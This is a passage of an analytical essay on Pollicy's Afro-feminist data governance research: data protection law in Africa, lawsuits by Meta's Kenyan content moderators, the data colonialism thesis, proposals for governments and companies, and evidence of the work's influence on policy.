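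Yet on the podcast Mwendwa regretted that Pollicy could no longer scrape platforms for public-interest research, as it did around Uganda's 2021 election. She didn't say that the people whose posts were scraped had agreed, and asking each of them would have been impractical. If scraping without consent is always wrong, Pollicy's research was wrong too.

She defended this by pointing to its purpose, saying that platforms keep changing their rules without regard for the public interest. Nissenbaum's approach strengthens her defence. People who post about candidates during an election are speaking in a public debate, and a study of how much of that speech abuses women stays close to that setting, while selling an image generator trained on the same people's photographs does not. Requiring full personal control would not separate the two cases, because neither the researcher nor the company asked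 for permission.

A good purpose is too easy a test on its own, since an AI company can also say that its product serves the public. Researchers could show how their work differs by removing names, publishing only totals, deleting the raw posts afterwards and submitting the plan to an outside ethics committee. But a woman who deleted a post might still object to a researcher keeping a copy, even for a good cause.

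### What the law now covers

In 2021 Iyer and colleagues counted 28 African states out of 55 with a data protection law, of which 15 had set up a data protection authority, the public body that enforces it. Zambia, Rwanda and Zimbabwe passed laws later that year, followed by Eswatini and Tanzania in 2022, Somalia in 2023, and Ethiopia, Malawi and Cameroon in 2024. These nine bring the total to about 37, or two-thirds of African states, and there may be others. Kenya and Uganda, which the 2021 report listed as having a law but no authority, now have both. A current total for authorities is harder to give, partly because a law can create an authority years before it has staff.

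All four countries in Bobina's 2024 study had data protection laws, but her interviewees said the authorities enforcing them lacked money and independence. One said that after a data breach at a Zambian mobile money company, "everybody in the room felt like we were making up things as we go". Global Voices (2021) reported that Unwanted Witness assessed the Ugandan government and 32 large data collectors in 2021 and found low compliance among the companies.

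Many people don't know that they have rights to enforce. In Pollicy's earlier five-country survey of women, 95 percent of those in Uganda and 86 percent in Senegal knew of no law or policy protecting them online. An advocacy group, not a passenger, pursued SafeBoda.

Nigeria has taken the strongest action against a large foreign company. TechCabal reported in April 2026 that Meta had settled a $32.8 million penalty there over data privacy but had yet to pay in full a separate $220 million fine for unfair and discriminatory practices. Mwendwa told TechCabal that such cases are slow and expensive, and that a government may need a lawyer from the global north to testify. The Nigerian case suggests that "no remedy" is too strong, at least for a country whose market Meta wants to keep. Malawi would have less leverage. A fine paid to a government also doesn't compensate the people whose data the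 company misused.

Bobina also points out that the laws mostly protect information that identifies a person and leave out anonymised and aggregated data, a gap that better enforcement would not close. A lender could use aggregated phone records to decide that women in one district are bad risks, and charge all of them more without handling any individual's file. Individual consent would offer these women almost no protection. Mwendwa has named loan scoring as one of the ways in which data shape people's lives.

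### The workers behind the systems

Pollicy's researchers extend the argument from people who supply data to people who process data. Bobina writes that supposedly automatic systems hide the labour of many people, largely in the global south, who work in precarious conditions. Data labellers mark up examples for AI systems to learn from, and content moderators remove violent or abusive posts.

Data labelling also raises a problem of consent. According to TechCabal, Mwendwa's friends at the Data Labelers Association, an advocacy group, have documented workers who were told to expect a quick task, signed non-disclosure agreements and then saw extreme violence and child abuse. Workers can't meaningfully accept a risk that their employer hasn't described. Their situation is only partly comparable to data extraction, though, because they are selling their labour and many need the job.

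Kenyan courts have been dealing with the issue since 2022. In *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*, Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) recount that Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued in May 2022 over working conditions at Sama, Meta's contractor in Nairobi. In March 2023 another 43 moderators went to court, arguing that Meta was responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but the Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024.

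That ruling allowed the claims to go ahead without deciding whether Meta owes the workers anything. More claims have followed. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that thirty former moderators accuse Meta and Sama of abuse and intimidation and are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, still treated the question of who is accountable as open on 17 November, so the main dispute is probably undecided.

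In a separate case about harm from posts left online, two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group, allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hatred during the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022. One of the Ethiopians is the son of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, reports that the case was due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026 and argues that Kenya's government has in effect sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

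Those jobs are easy to lose. Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing a Meta contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). If a government presses for better conditions, the client can move the work elsewhere, which is good evidence for the unequal power that Pollicy describes. Simply ending the work would hurt many of the workers.

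### Is it colonialism?

Bobina describes all this as *data colonialism*, an idea from the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias. They argue that companies treat human life as a free raw material, much as colonial powers treated land and labour. The data taken from people's lives then make the companies money and give them a way to influence those people.

In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Iyer argued that foreign technology companies prevent local technology industries from developing, disrupt labour markets and cause political strife. She linked this to the demand for Congolese coltan, a mineral used in phones. On this view, a country can be formally independent and still depend on outsiders for its networks, its platforms and the terms on which its citizens use them.

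Couldry and Mejias compare data collection to colonialism because both take resources on a huge scale and present the taking as natural. They are comparing what the two systems do, not how violent they are, so they aren't equating clicking on bad terms of service with conquest, forced labour and killing. But this doesn't show that "colonialism" explains more than "monopoly" or "weak regulation" would.

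Data also differ from land because copying them leaves the original in place, so a Ugandan company could in principle use the same travel records as an American one. Defenders of the comparison can reply that the American company keeps its copy private and uses it to build a lead that no local rival can match. That argument is persuasive for a dominant platform but much less so for a supplier such as CleverTap, whose Ugandan client still had the data.

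The harder objection for Pollicy is about who is responsible. The Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE built most of the continent's network infrastructure, by Iyer's account, and African governments signed the contracts. A Kampala taxi app broke Uganda's law. Couldry and Mejias's thesis also covers Chinese companies, because they treat China as a second centre of data colonialism, and they think users in rich countries are exploited too. But the more widely the thesis applies, the less it explains about Africans in particular. Many Africans are at a practical disadvantage because the companies are further away, the regulators are poorer, and a government may need the investment too much to push back.

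## What changes do they propose, and how has the work been received?

It is hard to close the gaps in data about African women while ending data extraction, because an organisation that collects better data also has more data it could misuse. Proposals for doing both come from Pollicy's 2021 and 2024 reports, two documents from 2023 and Mwendwa's interviews.

### What governments would do

The 2021 report's most ambitious proposal is for governments to set up independent data centres. Iyer and colleagues seem to mean institutions that collect and publish data, rather than server facilities. The centres would be non-partisan and accountable to citizens, and would publish data openly, in usable formats, and in a way that lets others check and repeat the work. Pollicy repeated the proposal a month later in *The Afrofeminist Power Dynamics of Data Governance for African Women* (2021), a guest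 article for the technology and development site ICTworks. The article's example was the Humanitarian Data Exchange, where UN agencies, charities, governments and universities share data during emergencies.

Bobina adds that governments should disclose what they spend on gender equality. She found much of this information missing in all four countries she studied. Without this information, nobody can tell whether a ministry that promised gender data paid for it.

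In *Principles of Afro-feminist AI Data*, Sinha and Zulfa (2023) want governments to assess an AI system's likely effects before deploying it, again afterwards, and then periodically. (Bobina Zulfa also wrote the 2024 report.) Public feedback would influence whether a government adopts the system. Sinha and Zulfa acknowledge that most governments lack the skills for this, and suggest a standards body and a commission drawn from several sectors.

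They also want people to prove less about themselves when little is at stake, such as by showing an age range instead of their full identity. They cite research on Uganda's national ID, which people need for healthcare and SIM registration but women are less likely than men to have. Showing only an age range would give women with the card more privacy, but women who lack the documents to register would still need another way to get these services.

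Mwendwa told the Development Gateway podcast that feminist data governance would ensure that data from Africa benefits Africa first. Governments would probably also have to enforce this principle. Two organisations can use the same data at once, so "first" needs explaining. For example, a government could require a company to show a local benefit before exporting health records. Kenyan law allows transfers abroad with safeguards, but a Kenyan official told Bobina that such transfers are already becoming difficult to regulate. A strict rule that data must be used in Africa before it is used elsewhere would be even harder to enforce, and it could delay research that needs patients from several continents.

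### What technology companies would do

Iyer and colleagues ask social media companies to listen to feminists, hire them, and consider business models that let people co-own knowledge. They want moderators who understand local languages, and better ways to report abuse. They also want companies to help activists understand practices that suppress their posts, such as *shadowbanning*. A company that shadowbans an account limits who can see its posts without telling the owner, who can't appeal a restriction they don't know about.

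Mwendwa wants companies to hire more Africans, partly because of language. She told Kerley that Africans speak more than 1,000 languages and that hiring should reflect this. No company will employ moderators for all of them, so companies would have to choose which languages to cover, perhaps by number of speakers or by the risk of violence. Seniority matters too, because new employees will change little if they can't delay a harmful product. Mwendwa also wants companies to use gender data to stop abuse before it reaches women, instead of asking those who have suffered it to solve the problem.

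Mwendwa proposes that communities create and vet datasets, which would give people a say before a company trains a system. This would work best for a small collection, such as recordings of one language, where speakers could remove private conversations and correct transcripts.

Sinha and Zulfa object that people refused a loan by an automated system can't find out how it scored them or appeal. They want clear rules on automated decisions. Such rules might require a lender to give its main reasons, correct wrong information and have a person review the case. Bobina asks companies to look for risks to the people whose data they hold, and to invest in jobs, skills and services for those people's communities. This investment would address the complaint that Africans gain little from their data, but it wouldn't make up for a lack of consent.

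### What funders and feminist groups would do

Iyer and colleagues want funders to pay for feminist research and for training that reaches beyond single organisations, because an organisation loses the skills when trained staff leave. Pollicy's *Afro-Feminist Data Futures Manifesto* (2023), which followed a July meeting of 25 activists, scholars and human rights defenders, calls for flexible and continuous funding from donors.

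The 2021 report also proposes that feminist groups pool their data, agree on common indicators and set their own ethical rules. If five women's shelters each record 40 cases a year, together they might see a pattern that none could see alone. But they would have to define a case in the same way and recognise when a woman had visited two shelters, or they would count her twice. Any information that identifies her across shelters also makes a leak more dangerous. Competition for grants is another obstacle, which a donor could reduce by paying for the shared dataset.

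Mwendwa asks civil society groups to work in more local languages and to start research now, with whatever skills they have. Starting right away is reasonable for a group asking market traders which apps they use, but it would be risky for one interviewing survivors of violence. She also wants local elected officials to talk to their communities about data, and on the podcast she promoted Pollicy's own materials for training them.

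### The six pillars

Bobina's 2024 report offers six "pillars" for governing gender data. She intends them to prompt ideas and gives few concrete measures, so the examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Pillar | What Bobina asks for | What might change |
|---|---|---|
| Data justice | Take account of past and present harms, and offer redress | A lender that used to refuse most women stops training its software on those decisions |
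| Data literacy | Help citizens and policymakers understand data well enough to influence their use | A county trains assembly members before they vote on a health database |
| Situated knowledge | Value what people know from their own lives and bodies, and record the context | A hospital reads women's accounts of childbirth alongside its own records |
| Decoloniality | Give weight to local and indigenous knowledge, and stay open to correction | Researchers learn the local words for an illness before they write survey categories |
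| Legal plurality | Recognise community forms of justice as well as state law | A woman can take a complaint about a leaked record to a local mediator |
| Feminist movement building | Fund feminist organisations and listen to them | A ministry pays women's groups to review a draft data law and answers their comments publicly |

The 2021 report defines data justice as fairness in how people are made visible, represented and treated. Bobina goes further because she thinks fairness is too weak a standard if it ignores history. A lender that asks every applicant for a land title treats women and men alike, but if inheritance customs have kept women from owning land, the rule excludes mostly women.

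### An illustration: redesigning a county health survey

This example is invented. It applies the proposals to one survey, but the practical details aren't Pollicy's.

Suppose a Kenyan county wants to know why pregnant women miss clinic appointments. Officials plan to ask the heads of 2,000 households about distance and cost.

In the redesigned survey, women from several villages, including some with disabilities, choose the questions with nurses and a statistician. They add questions about who decides whether a woman may travel and whether clinic staff have humiliated her. The statistician keeps the standard wording for some questions so that the county can compare its results with national figures. Interviewers speak to the women themselves, in private and in the language each woman prefers.

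If each of these interviews costs two-thirds more, the same budget covers 1,200 people instead of 2,000. With a simple random sample, the margin of error on a result near 50 percent rises from about 2.2 to 2.8 percentage points. That is a small loss if household heads say that 10 percent of women need permission to travel and the women themselves say 30 percent. If the answers barely differ, the county gains little accuracy, though the women have more privacy. A pilot could measure the difference by interviewing household heads in some villages and women in others.

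Interviewers ask for consent at the start and again before the sensitive questions. They ask separately for consent to share answers with outside researchers. They record no names or phone numbers. Each woman gets a plain card with a code, and for 60 days she can call a free number, read out the code and have her answers deleted. The county then erases the codes, so she can no longer withdraw. The interviewer tells her about this limit in advance.

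The county encrypts the answers and limits access to two staff members. It publishes totals, leaves out very small groups, and discusses the findings at public meetings. A committee that includes some of the women who wrote the questions decides who else may see the detailed answers. The committee might accept a university studying maternal deaths and refuse an insurer that wants to set premiums.

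If someone leaks the answers, a woman can complain to an officer outside the health department or to the national data protection authority. She can also ask for help from a mediator she trusts, without giving up her right to go to the authority.

### Problems with the proposals

The 2021 report calls for open data and for women to have full control over their personal data. Open data can also help the companies that Pollicy accuses of extraction. A Kenyan official in Bobina's study described a debate over who benefits when companies build products from open data and sell them to the governments that published the data. One answer is to publish totals and restrict the detailed records. Sinha and Zulfa suggest data trusts, in which trustees manage data on other people's behalf, but somebody would have to choose the trustees and be able to remove them.

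Iyer and colleagues' interviewees suspected governments of manipulating statistics, yet the report recommends that governments set up the independent data centres. Requiring that others be able to check and repeat the centres' work partly addresses this, because it makes manipulation easier to detect. The ICTworks article broadens the proposal to "governments and other stakeholders", which would allow others to set up the centres. Neither version specifies who would appoint the directors or guarantee the budget. Bobina's interviewees said that data protection authorities already lack money and independence, and a data centre that embarrassed a minister could face the same problems.

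The manifesto contains the line "Data Sovereignty should be eliminated!" and, in the same clause, a commitment to lobby governments to invest in data infrastructure within Africa, including data centres. It doesn't define data sovereignty. If the term means state control over citizens' data, the two demands are compatible, since a government can pay for a data centre without having the right to read the data stored there. This reading fits the manifesto's support for personal control and its rejection of states using data for profit or manipulation. If the term means community control, the line conflicts with *Principles of Afro-feminist AI Data*, where Sinha and Zulfa praise Indigenous peoples' progress on data sovereignty.

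Storing data on local servers wouldn't determine who controls it. A foreign company can run a data centre in Nairobi, and local police may find it easier to seize data stored there.

Legal plurality could harm some of the women it is meant to help. Bobina predicts that community justice will be cheaper, faster and more familiar than the courts, citing a 2005 paper on customary law and poor people's access to justice. But in some communities women need men's permission even to join a research discussion, and a forum run by those men may not give them a fair hearing. If a nurse has revealed that a woman has HIV, a public hearing would spread the news further. Bobina requires these legal frameworks to be grounded in intersectionality, which is a partial safeguard. A stronger one would let the woman choose the forum, keep the hearing private and go to court if she disagreed with the outcome.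 Village mediators would still have little power over a company such as Meta.

The manifesto also includes a slogan demanding "immediate punishment" for online abusers, but the commitment that follows is milder, calling on users, policymakers and companies to address harassment. Iyer and colleagues warned in 2021 that regulation could stifle free expression and that computer misuse laws had disproportionately punished women. Quick punishment without a fair hearing could make that worse.

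### Facebook commissioned the 2021 report

Facebook supported and commissioned the 2021 study, according to Pollicy's archived project page. The current page, *Afro Feminist Data Futures*, lists Meta as a partner. The project's stated aim was to recommend how technology companies share non-commercial datasets. This aim probably directed attention towards sharing data and away from whether the companies should collect so much.

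Iyer and colleagues criticize Facebook even though it funded their work, which makes the criticism more credible. They discuss the Cambridge Analytica scandal and shadowbanning on Instagram, which Facebook owned, and quote an activist who thought Facebook and WhatsApp unsafe for sensitive work. Their advice that technology companies fund data training deserves more caution, since Pollicy runs such training itself.

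Other funders contributed indirectly to the AI work. *Towards Afro-feminist AI* (Sinha and Zulfa, 2023), a companion handbook, credits earlier research funded by the Mozilla Foundation, a UN regional commission and a university association.

### Invitations and citations

Pollicy's work has brought it many invitations. Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, whose book *Data Feminism* shaped the 2021 report, agreed to speak at its launch webinar. The Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, featured Iyer in *What does the future of feminist AI look like?*. The Development Gateway host called herself a "huge fan girl" and praised Pollicy's report on African women in AI as accessible. These are good evidence that people in the field want to hear from Pollicy, but they don't test its research. The ICTworks article is even weaker evidence because Pollicy wrote it.

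The work has received some scholarly recognition. In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) list "Neema et al., 2023", probably citing Neema Iyer by her first name, among the works that have taken up their principles. Klein and D'Ignazio are hardly neutral, though, since Pollicy had adopted their framework.

*African Data Ethics* (Barrett, Okolo and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for data science that, like Pollicy, addresses colonialism and data dispossession. It describes African practitioners as already spreading principles on these subjects. The overlap suggests that Pollicy's concerns are common in the field, but it isn't evidence that Pollicy influenced the framework.

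No one outside Pollicy seems to have published a sustained critique of its proposals. That may be because few critics have examined them closely, so the lack of critique shouldn't count as agreement.

### Has the work changed policy?

There is no clear evidence that Pollicy shaped the African Union's Data Policy Framework, which guides member states' data policies. The African Union Commission brought in a think tank, Research ICT Africa, to help a task team draft it in 2021, with support from Germany's development agency. The African Union also credits contributors from UN agencies, the EU and GSMA. Pollicy describes its project, *Promoting Gender Equality in Data Governance and Policymaking*, as a response to the framework's adoption in 2022.

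Pollicy may have more influence over how countries apply the framework. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #37 Her Data,Her Policies* (2024) records a session on this that the African Union Development Agency held at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2024. Bonnita Nyamwire, Pollicy's head of research, sat on the panel with a Meta manager, a data scientist from the Kenyan telecom company Safaricom and an adviser to Egypt's technology minister. Nyamwire proposed building gender into the planning of national statistics, training data collectors and giving communities a say in how others use their data. The moderator had already said that countries should apply a "gender lens" to the framework, so the agency already agreed with her general aim. Pollicy would have influenced policy if a country adopted one of those measures because of its advice.

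In the interview with Kaplan, Mwendwa said that the Afrofeminist Internet Scorecard had let women from seven African countries, and LGBTQ+ communities, rate how digital platforms treat them, and that this led to "real policy conversations" in countries such as Uganda and Kenya. Pollicy's own summary instead describes an assessment of challenges and progress towards an Afrofeminist internet in the seven countries. Pollicy's *Afrofem Internet Scorecard* (2024) drew on workshops and consultations, so participants may well have judged platforms as part of it.

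Her claim about policy is modest, since a single meeting with officials could count as a conversation. She named no official, meeting or bill, and nothing else confirms that the conversations took place. Minutes of a meeting or a submission to a parliamentary committee would support the claim. Showing that the Scorecard changed a law would require stronger evidence, such as an amendment that adopted one of its recommendations.

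Before the June 2025 conference in Hamburg where Mwendwa was due to speak, Kaplan asked her about the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI, an initiative of the UN Development Programme and Germany's development ministry. She welcomed its values of human dignity, inclusivity and sustainability, but said that such declarations matter only if they "lead to change on the ground". She wanted people from the global south to have a central role in making the rules. She also wanted accountability for past exploitation of data, and measures of how AI affects different groups as well as how well it performs.
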